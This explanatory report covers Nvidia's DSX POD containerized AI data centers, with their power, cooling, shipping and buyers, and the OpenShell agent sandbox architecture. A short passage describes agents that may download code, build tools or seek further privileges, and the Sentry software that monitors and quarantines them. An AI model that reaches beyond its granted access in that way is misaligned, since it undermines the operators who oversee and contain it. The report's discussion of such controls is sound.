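# Nvidia's DSX POD data centers and OpenShell agent architecture, announced at GTC Berlin in October 2026

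## What Nvidia announced in Berlin

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips, and much of the accompanying software, that AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use to train and run their models. It presents new products at GTC, a conference held several times a year in different cities. GTC came to Berlin from 20 to 22 October 2026, with the main speech at 11 a.m. on the 21st, according to ComputerBase's *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, spoke at the Tempodrom auditorium to about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (ABC News, 2026). He presented DSX POD, a design for data centers that partner companies build in a factory, and the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a design for running AI agents under enforced limits. He also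 urged Europe to build AI computing capacity faster.

A DSX POD arrives in containers. Nvidia's partners install its newest computers in them at a factory, along with the cabling, power equipment and liquid cooling, and test the whole assembly before it leaves. At a prepared site, one where foundations, electricity, cooling connections and network links are ready beforehand, Nvidia expects installation to take as little as 14 days instead of six months. Its target for partners' deliveries is early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026), so what Huang had to offer in October was a plan and a schedule. (The AP story has the name as "DSK Pod", which is a slip.)

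The OpenShell Reference Architecture concerns the AI agents that run on such machines. An agent is an AI model running in a program that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a database, and take many steps on its own. OpenShell is Nvidia's open-source software for running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and connections a program can reach. The Reference Architecture combines this software with particular Nvidia hardware. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) lists Vera Rubin systems for the models, Vera central processors for the programs around them, and BlueField data processing units. Huang said agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". A data processing unit is a separate processor that handles network traffic and security outside the main computer. In this architecture,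 BlueField also runs Sentry, security software that monitors the agents and can quarantine them.

Huang's appeal to Europe was friendlier than the headlines suggest. The AP reported that he urged a lagging industry to get going, on a continent with about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, but he also said from the stage that Europe's AI economy "is starting, and it's accelerating". According to KSL's *Nvidia's Huang hails Europe's AI potential, flanked by robot ducks* (2026), he believes European engineering gives the continent an edge in robotics and other AI that acts on the physical world. Tsai (2026), in *Nvidia DSX POD challenges traditional AI data center construction*, sums up the company's message as a call for Europe to produce AI and not only consume it. Producing AI requires data centers full of the equipment Nvidia sells, so it is hard to separate the advice from the sales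 pitch.

Nvidia's other announcements in Berlin covered robots, telecoms work with Nokia and European operators, data tools for agents, and the RTX Spark laptop.

### Tokens, factories and reference designs

Nvidia calls a data center built to train and run AI models an "AI factory". The factory's output is tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model reads and produces. A short, common word is usually one token, while a long, rare word is split into several. In a post on its Vera Rubin computers, Nvidia puts consumption at more than 10 quadrillion tokens a year. Most of that has so far come from people using AI, but the company expects most of it to come from AI systems interacting with each other in the future.

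Huang told the Berlin audience that "AI is a manufacturing industry," according to *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product* (Kerravala, 2026). On this view, an owner should judge a data center like a production line, by output per unit of power or money, and a finished building full of unconnected computers is worth nothing yet. *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) quotes Huang drawing that conclusion himself: "An AI factory creates value when it starts producing tokens." This measure works well enough for comparing two machines that run the same model. It is less useful for judging what customers get for their money, because it counts tokens equally whether or not the answer is right.

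In Berlin, Nvidia announced a reference design and a reference architecture rather than finished products. A reference design is a tested engineering plan that other companies build products from, and a reference architecture is a similar plan for a combination of software and hardware. According to Nvidia's technical post on DSX POD (Nvidia, 2026), Nvidia supplies the validated design, while partners manufacture the containers, adapt them to the region and the customer, install them and support them afterwards. Nvidia still regards conventional construction as an important option. Much therefore depends on the partners, including whether the containers arrive on time. Until someone builds the design and measures it, any performance figure Nvidia gives is a forecast of what a faithful build should achieve.

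### The Vera Rubin platform

A rack is a metal cabinet for computers. In an ordinary data center, each server in a rack is a separate computer that exchanges data with the others over a network. This works well for many small jobs but poorly for a large AI model, because the model does not fit in one processor's memory and the processors that share it have to exchange intermediate results for every token. A rack-scale computer connects the processors in the cabinet with much faster links, so software can spread one model across all of them and treat them as a single machine.

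The rack-scale computer in a DSX POD is the Vera Rubin NVL72. It joins 72 Rubin graphics processors, which do most of a model's arithmetic, and 36 Vera central processors, which run ordinary programs and supply the graphics processors with data. NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between processors, connects the graphics processors over copper cable. Nvidia first showed the rack at the CES trade fair in January 2026 (StorageReview, 2026). By the end of June, Nvidia and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, had validated it, according to Albertson (2026) in *Computing architecture redefined*. In mid-2026 Nvidia announced that production was ramping up to full volume. The first production shipments were due in the fall, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. On that schedule, the racks had at most just begun to reach customers when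 Huang spoke. Some of the hardware is already in use outside Nvidia, since CoreWeave has timed agent software on Vera processors, according to Nvidia (2026) in its post on the OpenShell Reference Architecture.

So far, most figures for the rack's efficiency come from Nvidia. The company claims the rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, the GB200 NVL72. For agents, Gibson cites 30 times the throughput per megawatt but doesn't name the system used for comparison.

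The DSX POD is different from the "Vera Rubin POD", a supercomputer that Nvidia presented in March 2026. The October announcement was about how to house and deliver such machines. The Vera Rubin POD has 40 racks and 1,152 Rubin graphics processors, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026). That number of processors fills sixteen NVL72 racks, and the other 24 racks hold different equipment from the same platform, which has seven kinds of chip and five kinds of rack-scale system. A DSX POD holds seven NVL72 racks, according to Kerravala, and so 504 graphics processors.

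### From chips to whole data centers

Nvidia has been expanding beyond chips for years. It sold graphics processors, then the circuit boards that carry them, then complete racks. It also designed whole clusters. The best known is the DGX SuperPOD, a design for joining many of Nvidia's DGX computers into one system with Nvidia's own network equipment. *NVIDIA Unveils Advanced DGX SuperPOD With Blackwell GPUs* describes a version in which each DGX B300 computer has eight network adapters and two data processing units in addition to its graphics processors. Each step left customers with less to assemble, but the SuperPOD design covered only the computer room. Someone else still had to find the electricity and design the cooling and the building.

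DSX is Nvidia's framework for that remaining part, in which a data center's computing, networking, power, cooling and control software are designed together. Huang launched it in Washington in October 2025 as Omniverse DSX, a blueprint for sites from 100 megawatts to several gigawatts. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The process Nvidia described then starts with a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the unbuilt data center. Engineers at the construction firm Jacobs arrange the hall in the simulation, using 3D models of real equipment from suppliers such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Software from Cadence then predicts how heat and electricity will behave in it. After construction, the operators keep the simulation running to monitor and adjust the real site.

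The blueprint also included software for running the data center. DSX Flex adjusts power demand to conditions on the electricity grid, DSX Boost is meant to get more computing from the same power, and DSX Exchange connects the building's control systems with the computers. Nvidia developed the method at a research center on a site of the data center company Digital Realty in Manassas, Virginia. At the launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, as saying of the blueprint that partners could use "as much or as little as needed".

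In March 2026, Nvidia (2026) adapted the framework to its new computers with a Vera Rubin DSX reference design and made the simulation blueprint generally available. It expanded DSX again at GTC Taipei in June. *NVIDIA DSX gives infrastructure builders a full-stack platform for AI factories* describes the expanded version as a common framework from design to operation, with open-source software libraries and programming interfaces alongside the engineering plans. DSX POD, the factory-built version, followed four months later.

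The 2025 blueprint already relied on prefabricated modules from Bechtel and Vertiv, and Nvidia acknowledges in its DSX POD post that modular data centers exist. The company presents the contents of the container as the harder problem, because partners have to install complete racks with their liquid cooling and network cables, test them as a working system, and transport them without anything going out of specification. DSX POD may also be meant for different customers. Kerravala expects gigawatt campuses to keep using conventional construction, where they have economies of scale, and sees the best market for DSX POD in projects of several hundred megawatts.

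### Why the buildings and the agent software came together

In Berlin, Nvidia announced DSX POD, a container full of computers, and OpenShell, a program that restricts what software may do. The way an agent uses a data center connects the two.

When a company asks an agent to find out why last month's invoices do not add up, the model processes the request and generates tokens that amount to an instruction, such as opening a certain spreadsheet or running a short script. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the instruction and returns the result as more tokens. The model then generates the next instruction, and the loop can continue for hours. The model needs graphics processors, while opening files and running scripts needs central processors. An operator who expects many agents needs enough of both, because the model cannot use a tool's result until the tool finishes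 running.

Tools also let an agent do more damage than a model that only writes text, which may explain a company's invoices wrongly but can't delete them. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list them in advance. Nvidia points out in its OpenShell post that an agent may download code, build new tools or ask for further privileges. It concludes that "An agent cannot govern itself" and that the controls belong in the infrastructure underneath. According to Nvidia, this kind of sandbox keeps restrictions on files and network connections in force when the agent runs code it has written or starts other programs. If one accepts that controls belong in the infrastructure, it is natural for the company that supplies the infrastructure to supply the controls as well.

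Huang had already introduced OpenShell in March 2026 to let companies safely run agents set up with OpenClaw, a program that lets a developer start an agent with a single command (Nvidia, 2026). In September Nvidia made OpenShell part of a wider agent safety platform, and in October it presented the Reference Architecture, which centers on Vera Rubin.

Kerravala reads the Berlin announcements as a single strategy, in which Nvidia has gone from selling the most important component in AI to selling the way of operating it. That fairly describes Nvidia's aims, but an operator can adopt either design without the other, although Nvidia would like to sell Vera Rubin hardware for both. The DSX POD plan covers computing, networking, storage, power, liquid cooling, cabling and mechanical design, but no agent software. OpenShell does not need a DSX POD. Nvidia extends the Reference Architecture to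 small machines such as the DGX Spark, and it can also run on Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud systems.

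## What is inside a DSX POD

A DSX POD contains seven Vera Rubin NVL72 racks and the network, cooling and electrical equipment they need, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on Data Center Knowledge. An Nvidia representative cited in the report said that the container takes in electricity through a standardized 800-volt direct-current connection and that its pipes are installed before it leaves the factory. Nvidia's own post confirms the general contents, but the summary at the top gives no quantities for the subsystems it names, so the rack count and voltage given here come from the trade press.

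Nvidia keeps its detailed engineering documents for Vera Rubin sites on a portal for partners. It publishes an outline for conventional buildings, the *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, based on a design guide from August 2026. Its figures apply only roughly to a container, since a building has more room for pumps, pipes and spare equipment.

While a POD is running, electricity, cool liquid and data enter the container, and warm liquid and data leave it. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so a container that draws two megawatts has to get rid of about two megawatts of heat.

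### Processors, links and storage

The seven racks hold 504 graphics processors and 252 central processors, 36 of the latter in each rack. The Taiwanese manufacturer GIGABYTE sells the same racks in groups of eight, and its *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 165.6 terabytes of fast memory for a group. That is 20.7 terabytes per rack, so seven racks should have about 145. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. One rack can hold such a model with plenty of room left for the text that users are working on.

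The number seven is slightly surprising, because Nvidia's example of a conventional hall has up to eight racks in a row. Perhaps network switches or cooling equipment take the eighth place.

According to Nvidia, each graphics processor in a rack exchanges data with the others over NVLink at 3.6 terabytes per second, for a total of about 260 across the rack. Nvidia's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* lists nine switches that direct this traffic in the company's own version of the rack. Traffic between racks goes through network adapters with ports that carry 800 gigabits, or 0.1 terabytes, per second in each direction. The NVLink figure combines both directions, so each processor's NVLink connection carries 1.8 terabytes per second each way, 18 times as much as a single port. Software therefore keeps the heaviest exchanges within one rack where possible.

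Each DGX rack also has 18 BlueField-4 processors, the type that runs Sentry, Nvidia's software for monitoring agents. If partners keep that configuration, a POD has 126 of them.

A job too large for seven racks has to run across several containers. On conventional sites, Nvidia limits the cluster network's fiber links to 500 meters and places the network core between the halls to stay within that distance. Containers using the same optical equipment as those sites would have to stand fairly close together to train one model, which is harder on an awkwardly shaped site.

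Nvidia includes storage in the DSX POD design, but ServerNews does not list it among the equipment, so its location is unclear. Storage supplies training data to the processors and receives checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that operators save in case something fails. In the conventional design, the fast storage is in the network core, outside the computing halls. A POD might similarly rely on storage in a separate container or a nearby building.

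The racks may have too few central processors for an operator running many agents. The OpenShell Reference Architecture adds separate Vera systems for the agents' work, but ServerNews mentions only NVL72 racks in the DSX POD.

### Why 800-volt direct current

The electricity grid delivers alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, but chips need direct current, which flows one way, at around one volt. Equipment between the power station and the chip converts the current and lowers the voltage, and each step loses some energy as heat.

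Electrical power is voltage times current (P = VI), so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. At 54 volts, a common level for distributing power inside a rack, a rack that draws 240 kilowatts needs 240,000 ÷ 54, or about 4,444 amps. At 800 volts, it needs 300 amps. All seven racks together need about 31,100 amps at 54 volts and 2,100 amps at 800 volts.

The current matters because a conductor's resistance turns part of the power into heat, according to the formula loss = I²R. If the path to the rack has a resistance of 0.0001 ohms, it wastes 1,975 watts at 54 volts and 9 watts at 800. Raising the voltage about 15 times cuts the loss by a factor of about 220, because the loss depends on the square of the current. Engineers use much of this gain to make the copper thinner. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What's Next for Gigawatt Scale AI Factories*,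 800 volts removes the need for 200-kilogram copper bars to feed a single rack. The article is referring to racks of Kyber, a denser design that Nvidia plans for later.

The comparison with 54 volts illustrates the physics clearly but overstates the benefit to a whole site, because 54-volt power travels only a meter or two inside the rack. Outside the rack, the realistic alternative is alternating current at 415 or 480 volts. Nvidia claims that the same size of conductor carries 85% more power than it would at 415 volts, and that the system needs 45% less copper.

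A rough calculation supports Nvidia's figure of 85% more power through the same copper. Direct current at 800 volts needs two conductors and delivers 400 watts per amp for each. Three-phase alternating current at 415 volts delivers about 240 watts per amp for each of three conductors, or 180 if a neutral wire is counted as a fourth. The gain is therefore between 67% and 122%, a range that includes Nvidia's figure. The copper saving follows from the same figure, since delivering the same power would take 1 ÷ 1.85, or 54%, as much copper. StorageReview gives a gain of more than 150% through the same copper, presumably from a different comparison.

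Nvidia also chose 800 volts because manufacturers already have experience with suitable parts. The company points out that electric cars and solar plants use the same voltage.

Because a DSX POD takes a standard 800-volt input, alternating current must be converted to direct current before it reaches the container. In the full version of Nvidia's plan, equipment at the edge of the site converts 13,800-volt grid power directly into 800-volt direct current. Operators with ordinary electrical systems can instead use a power rack, due in the second half of 2026, that produces 800-volt direct current next to the computers and requires no changes to the building's wiring, according to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. In either case, buying and connecting the conversion equipment is part of preparing the site for a DSX POD.

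The supply chain for 800-volt direct-current power is young. Nvidia counts more than 80 manufacturers and infrastructure companies building products to a transformer specification that had reached version 0.3 in July 2026. *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories* (Tarre, 2026) describes the DSX designs as a path from alternating current through mixed systems to sites that use only 800-volt direct current. The NVL72 does not require the change, since Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a reference design that supplies the racks with 480-volt alternating current. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reports that an NVL72 was running OpenAI workloads in July at the laboratory, which is near Nvidia's headquarters, and that Nvidia also demonstrated 800-volt power there.

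Inside the container, converters still have to reduce 800 volts to the level the chips use. For Kyber, Nvidia plans to do most of this in one step beside the graphics processor, with a 64-to-1 converter that brings 800 volts down to about 12, according to Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*. The NVL72 racks in a DSX POD may well convert to 54 volts first.

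The demand for power also fluctuates. During training, thousands of processors compute at the same time and then wait for each other's results, so their power consumption rises and falls together. Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have studied how these swings reach the grid. Nvidia uses capacitors for the short swings and batteries for the longer ones. In its conventional design, the batteries connect to the site's main switchgear, far from the racks, but less power is lost over that distance because the voltage there is 34,500 volts. The graphics processors have no battery backup of their own in that design, so a POD built on the same principle would stop computing in a power cut unless the site supplied backup power.

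### Liquid cooling

Liquid cools the chips because they are packed too tightly for air to carry their heat away fast enough. The cool liquid absorbs heat as it flows through cold plates, metal blocks that sit against the chips. According to Nvidia, liquid cools the whole compute tray in the NVL72, the drawer that holds the processors.

Nvidia's conventional design has two separate loops, an inner one that carries clean coolant to the chips and an outer one that carries water between the building and the cooling plant. A coolant distribution unit, made up of pumps and a heat exchanger, passes heat from the inner loop to the outer one without mixing the liquids. This keeps dirt from the long outdoor pipes out of the narrow channels in the cold plates. If a DSX POD has these units inside, as the trade report's mention of cooling equipment suggests, only the less delicate outer loop has to cross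 the container's wall. If the units are outside, the installation crew would have to connect the inner loop on site and keep it clean.

Nvidia asks for a coolant flow of at least 1.5 liters per minute per kilowatt. A 240-kilowatt rack therefore needs at least 360 liters a minute, and seven racks need 2,520, enough to fill a bathtub in about four seconds. If the coolant absorbs heat as water does, it leaves the chips about 10°C warmer at that minimum flow.

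Some equipment in the conventional halls still needs air cooling, and a container probably needs some too. The site's equipment, such as dry coolers, releases the heat outdoors.

### How much power one container needs

ServerNews doesn't give a container's total power, so it has to be estimated from the racks. Published figures for a rack's power differ by more than a factor of two. The table multiplies each figure by seven and divides 100 megawatts by the result.

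| Power per rack | What the figure describes | Seven racks | Containers for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 kW | Average on Nvidia's example site, with cooling | 1.09 MW | about 91 |
| 240 kW | Maximum consumption, according to GIGABYTE | 1.68 MW | about 60 |
| 330 kW | Thermal design power, according to Nvidia | 2.31 MW | about 43 |

Thermal design power is the heat that engineers size the cooling to remove, so 330 kilowatts is reasonable for planning pipes but high for estimating consumption. GIGABYTE may also be describing a different configuration of the rack.

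The lowest figure is the example site's 240 megawatts divided by its 1,536 racks. Each hall at that site has 24 groups of racks instead of the usual 18, the density Nvidia specifies for its power-management software, DSX MaxLPS. With 18 groups per hall, the average would be 208 kilowatts per rack. The site therefore appears to have more racks than it could run at full power at the same time, though Nvidia does not specify a rack model for the example.

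The middle figure is the most useful for a container because it describes what an actual product may draw. By that figure, a DSX POD needs about 1.7 megawatts, and 100 megawatts would supply 60 of them, with some 30,000 graphics processors in total. This estimate assumes that all seven racks fit in one container, that they all run at maximum power, and that nothing else uses electricity. The last assumption is certainly false. On Nvidia's example site, the network core and its cooling add 22.8 megawatts, or almost 10%, to the 240 megawatts for computing. With the same addition, each container would need about 1.84 megawatts, and 100 megawatts would supply 54 of them.

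A 300-megawatt site would need roughly 180 containers by the simpler estimate, each with its own power, liquid and network connections. According to ServerNews, analysts at the market research firm IDC also see uses for the design in sovereign projects that require physically isolated equipment, small projects for specialized tasks, and computing close to its users. At under two megawatts each, one or two containers could suit those customers, who would have far fewer connections to make.

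### Why the racks are hard to ship

A DSX POD ships with its racks already full and connected, so every joint has to withstand the journey. Ordinary servers ship in padded boxes, and a technician at the destination installs them in a rack, plugs in the cables and returns any servers that do not start.

Weight is part of the difficulty. A rack of this class weighs well over a tonne, so seven weigh around ten tonnes, not counting the pipes, pumps and supporting frame. The load sits on a few small areas of floor, and it pushes sideways when a truck brakes and upward when a crane sets the container down hard. Nvidia lists structural loading among the engineering work behind the design, along with rack layout, cabling, reliability and service access. Service access conflicts somewhat with the others, because a technician needs space to pull out a heavy tray and a container has little.

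Vibration can loosen an electrical contact or shift an optical connector slightly out of alignment. That might disable one server in an ordinary rack, but in an NVL72 a bad link can slow or interrupt a job running on all 72 graphics processors. The rack's design reduces this risk slightly, because a circuit board in the middle of each compute tray replaces the cables that used to connect the tray's parts, leaving fewer plugs to work loose.

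Partners have to decide whether to drain the coolant before transport. Liquid left in the pipes adds weight, can freeze in winter and may leak onto electronics if a seal moves. Draining it avoids those risks, but then a crew has to refill the system on site, flush out any dirt and remove air bubbles, which would otherwise block the flow through a cold plate. A leak too small to notice in the factory can grow on the road, so the system needs another pressure check on arrival even if it passed one before departure.

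## How a DSX POD is built, delivered and switched on

In a conventional data center, most of the work of joining the computers into one system happens on site. According to Nvidia, a team usually chooses the site, designs the power and cooling, lays out the hall, and installs the racks and cables. It then tests the network and the computers in stages before opening the service to users. The stages need different specialists, and each depends on the one before, so a delay in the pipework also delays testing of the racks.

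The DSX POD design moves the installation and most of the testing into a factory. This work now happens while crews at the site lay the foundations and bring in power and network connections, instead of afterward.

### From the factory to the first token

Nvidia has named Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, as the first manufacturer of the containers. Foxconn will build them in Houston, Texas. By early November, it had exhibited a DSX POD container at its annual technology day, according to DIGITIMES's *Foxconn extends AI strategy to data center system integration* (2026).

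The racks probably reach this stage nearly finished. Manufacturers delivered earlier NVL72 racks already assembled and tested, so the DSX POD mainly adds the work of connecting seven racks with pipes, power lines and network cables.

Nvidia expects partners to "functionally test the integrated unit", which could mean several things. A short test shows that every processor starts and every link carries data. Running the container at full load for days also shows whether the cooling is adequate and exposes weak parts, many of which fail early in use. But full-load testing is demanding for a factory. A 300-megawatt project needs roughly 180 containers, and partners would have to finish one every two days to supply them within a year. If each ran for a week at 1.7 megawatts, three or four would be on test at any moment, and the factory would need about 6 megawatts of power and enough cooling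 to remove that heat.

The container then travels by truck, and by ship if it is going from Houston to Europe. At the site, a crane lowers it onto its foundation, and a crew connects the 800-volt supply, the water pipes and the optical fibers. The crew checks for leaks and starts the pumps before the processors, because a chip at full power overheats within seconds if the coolant stops. The crew can then repeat some of the factory tests, since a link that worked in Houston but fails at the site was probably damaged on the way.

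Finally, the operator installs the programs that divide work among the processors, loads a model and sends it a request. Nvidia says pre-tested software stacks are one of the ways DSX shortens this stage. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection takes only about 13 minutes. Most of the two weeks would go into connecting, checking and repairing.

| Step | Conventional build | DSX POD | Inside the 14 days? |
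|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations, power, outdoor cooling, network links | On site, before installation | On site, during factory work | No |
| Installing racks, pipes and cables | On site | In the factory | No |
| Testing the racks together | On site, in stages | Mostly in the factory | No |
| Transport | Separate racks and parts | A complete container | No |
| Connecting to power, water and network | On site | On site | Yes |
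| Final checks, software, first tokens | On site | On site | Yes |

### What the 14 days leave out

Huang's figures of six months and 14 days both cover the time from the start of deployment to the first tokens, according to 郑 (2026), in *英伟达推出DSX POD，缩短数据中心部署时间*. His written statement, quoted by Patrizio, has the looser "from months to weeks". Neither specifies when deployment starts. When Nvidia announced the Houston factory on 1 December, it said the 14 days begin when the equipment arrives, and only if the customer's site is ready, according to Yicai's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026).

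The two figures therefore cover different amounts of work. The six months presumably include installing and testing the racks, while the DSX POD figure leaves out that work because it is done earlier, in Houston. This makes no difference to a customer whose site is ready and whose container has arrived, but the factory's schedule also matters to a customer who is still placing an order.

A simple model shows how much. In a conventional build, the total time is the time to prepare the site plus six months of installation. With a DSX POD, it is either the preparation time or the time to build and ship the container, whichever is longer, plus half a month. Suppose the site takes 10 months to prepare. The conventional build then takes 16 months. If the container arrives after eight months, the DSX POD takes 10.5 and saves 5.5. If the container takes 14 months to arrive, the total is 14.5 months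 and the saving shrinks to 1.5. (This assumes that the racks for the conventional build arrive on time, which is generous.)

Preparing the site takes a lot of work before the 14 days start. Nvidia's overview of a whole campus covers the site, power, cooling, controls and network connections, and a container needs some version of each. Besides the foundations and connections, the customer must have a source of 800-volt current, outdoor coolers, and enough space for a truck and a crane. The power and cooling should also have been tested, which engineers normally do with load banks, large heaters that imitate the computers. Otherwise, any faults in the site's own equipment may not appear until the container is running, and fixing them will use up part of the 14 days. The wait for a grid connection also falls outside the 14 days and can last far longer than the installation.

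Producing a token is an easier endpoint to reach than it sounds, because one working rack can do it while the other six wait for repairs. A buyer would do better to ask how long it takes until all seven racks have run a demanding job together for several days, because the buyer is paying for the capacity of all seven.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia means 14 days for one container or for a whole site. A 100-megawatt site needs about 60 containers. If each took 14 days, one crew working on them one after another would need 840 days, and ten crews would need 84. Crews could finish sooner by specializing, with one connecting pipes while another tests the previous container, but at this scale the total time depends on how many qualified people a partner can send.

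The 14-day figure is still a target, as it was in October. Nvidia named its first manufacturer only in December and expects the containers to launch in early 2027, so no deployment has been completed that could test the figure.

### How fast can a conventional build be?

The best-known fast build is Colossus, a computer that xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, built in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It initially had 100,000 Nvidia graphics processors, about as many as 200 DSX PODs. Nvidia said in October 2024 that the facility and the computer had taken 122 days to build. xAI then doubled the number of processors in another 92 days.

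So xAI finished a far larger project, including converting the building, in about two-thirds of the time that Nvidia now gives as the conventional baseline. According to Nvidia's 2024 announcement, training in Memphis began 19 days after the first rack reached the floor. The factory-built container's 14 days are five days shorter, and this is the closest comparison because both counts start when computers reach a building or plot that is ready for them.

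That comparison is a little unfair to Nvidia. Training in Memphis could start before every rack was in place, and the racks arrived preassembled from the manufacturer. They held older servers with eight graphics processors each, which are easier to install than an NVL72. Few customers can spend as heavily as xAI did, or bring in gas turbines as it did when the grid could not supply enough power in time.

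Six months may well be normal for an ordinary company installing liquid-cooled racks for the first time, though the figure is round and the projects behind it are unclear. xAI's Memphis project shows that on-site integration doesn't have to take that long. The more believable case for the DSX POD is that it could let customers without xAI's money and workforce build almost as fast as xAI.

### Who does what, and who is responsible when a unit fails

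Nvidia leaves it to 17 partners to build, adapt, install and support the containers. ServerNews names seven of them. Bull, Dell, HPE and Lenovo make computers, while Eaton, Schneider Electric and Vertiv specialize in power and cooling equipment. A container needs both kinds of expertise, so many will probably contain major parts from at least two of these companies.

Having many suppliers gives customers a choice and spares Nvidia from running a construction business in every country. It also makes the product less standard. A partner that changes the pumps to suit a hot climate, or the electrical protection to meet a national code, has built something slightly different from what Nvidia validated. Under this division of work, the partner has to test the changed version.

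If a pipe joint leaks three weeks after installation and ruins several compute trays, the factory may have tightened it badly, the truck may have shaken it loose, or the site's pumps may have pushed the pressure too high. The design may also put too much strain on that joint, in which case every container has the same weakness. A different company would be at fault in each case, and seven racks of this class probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

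Since partners handle support, the customer would first call the partner that sold the container. The contract determines whether that partner pays for the repair or for the lost computing time. Nvidia gives the label DSX Ready to products it has qualified against its requirements. The label helps a buyer choose a pump or a power unit, but it is not a warranty.

Factory testing should make some of these disputes easier to settle. If the partner records pressures, temperatures and error rates before shipment, and the crew measures them again on arrival, both sides can see whether the damage happened in transit. Responsibility is harder to assign where the container connects to the site. A conventional project can have a general contractor who answers for the whole building, but a DSX POD customer may have one company responsible for everything inside the container and another for everything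 outside it. Dirty cooling water or unstable power from the site can then affect equipment that the other company is responsible for. A careful buyer would write limits for water quality and power stability into the two contracts, or pay one partner to take on the whole job.

### Why earlier container data centers stayed rare

Companies have been putting computers in shipping containers for about twenty years. In 2006 Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, showed Project Blackbox, a 20-foot container that could hold up to 280 servers and needed only power, chilled water and a network connection. Google revealed in 2009 that it had been running a data center made of 45 containers since 2005, with up to 1,160 servers in each. Sun's product never sold in large numbers, and Google went back to ordinary data halls.

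Containers had practical drawbacks. Technicians had little room to work, and each container needed its own pumps, fans and electrical equipment, which servers in a large hall could share. The interior suited the servers of one period, while a building can outlast several generations of hardware. The benefit was also small, because ordinary servers were easy to install on site.

The cloud companies kept the idea for places where a building is impractical. Microsoft introduced its Azure Modular Datacenter in 2020 for uses such as mobile command posts and mines, with a satellite link for sites without a good connection. Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed in 2023 with a rugged unit for the US Department of Defense. Chang (2026), in *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories*, places both at the "edge", meaning computing close to where people use it, and contrasts them with Nvidia's aim of supplying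 AI factories. Both look like the DSX POD but compete with it less than the resemblance suggests, because a military unit has to work in a desert with a poor connection, while a DSX POD goes to a site that has taken months to prepare.

A closer precedent is JUPITER, a European supercomputer at the Jülich research center in Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and occupies a data center made of about 50 container modules. Bull, then trading as Eviden, built it with the German company ParTec. The European authorities signed the contract in October 2023 and the German chancellor opened the machine in September 2025, although part of it was running by June of that year. Containers can therefore house a very large AI computer, but JUPITER still took almost two years from contract to opening, so a project can take much longer than its installation period.

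Two changes have made containers more useful since Sun and Google tried them. Computing hardware has become denser. Google's containers drew up to 250 kilowatts each, and a DSX POD should draw almost seven times as much, so each crane lift delivers far more computing. Installation has also become harder because it now involves liquid cooling and links that have to work across 72 processors, so moving it to a factory saves a good deal more than it did when the work consisted of sliding servers into a rack.

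Changing hardware has become a bigger problem, however, because Nvidia replaces its main platform much more often than anyone replaces a building, and it already plans the denser Kyber racks. Nvidia expects standardized connections to let customers keep adding containers. If later containers use the same connections, an operator could also replace an old container with a new one, which is easier than refitting a hall. But a newer container may need more power and cooling than the old spot provides, in which case the operator has to prepare the site again.

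### Who is likely to buy one

According to ServerNews, Nvidia says the design is for organizations that want to bring hundreds of megawatts into operation quickly. The isolated sovereign systems, specialized projects and edge computing that IDC has in mind are much smaller. Chang assigns edge computing to Microsoft and AWS.

IDC's view fits the economics of a single container better. A hospital group or defense ministry that needs two megawatts of computing probably has no staff who can install liquid-cooled racks, and it will not hire them for one job. Buying a container with the racks already installed makes sense, even at a higher price. A separate container is also easy to isolate, since the owner can fence it off and control the few connections into it.

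A developer building several hundred megawatts can hire specialists and keep them busy for years, so its best reason to buy containers is that it can add capacity in small steps. It can start earning money from the first container while crews are still preparing the ground for the hundredth, whereas a large hall earns nothing until builders finish it. A crew that has connected 50 identical units should also be quick with the next one. But the developer has to maintain more than a hundred separate enclosures, each with its own cooling equipment, doors, alarms and possible leaks.

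Buyers in the first year therefore seem more likely to be small. Developers of large projects have more to lose from an untried product and will want to see someone else's container run through a summer first. Nvidia's partners could still win a few big orders early if a developer has power available but no building to use it in.

### Whether parts could hold up deliveries

A factory can assemble containers only as fast as the parts arrive. The DSX POD uses the same racks as conventional data centers, so it increases demand for Nvidia's chips without increasing the supply. Taiwanese server makers are helping to ramp up Vera Rubin production, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. The added output should help with the first deliveries, but cloud companies and AI labs want the same systems.

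In Berlin, Nvidia described a large expansion of its supply chain, ServerNews reports. Over the next three years, manufacturers are to raise their capacity for substrates, the small layered boards that connect chips to the larger circuit boards beneath them, to 2.5 times the present level. Capacity for advanced packaging, which joins several chips and their memory into one component, is to more than quadruple by 2028. The steepest increase is in optical modules that sit right beside a network chip and turn its electrical signals into light. Their production is to reach 15 times its present level by mid-2027 and then double by the end of 2028.

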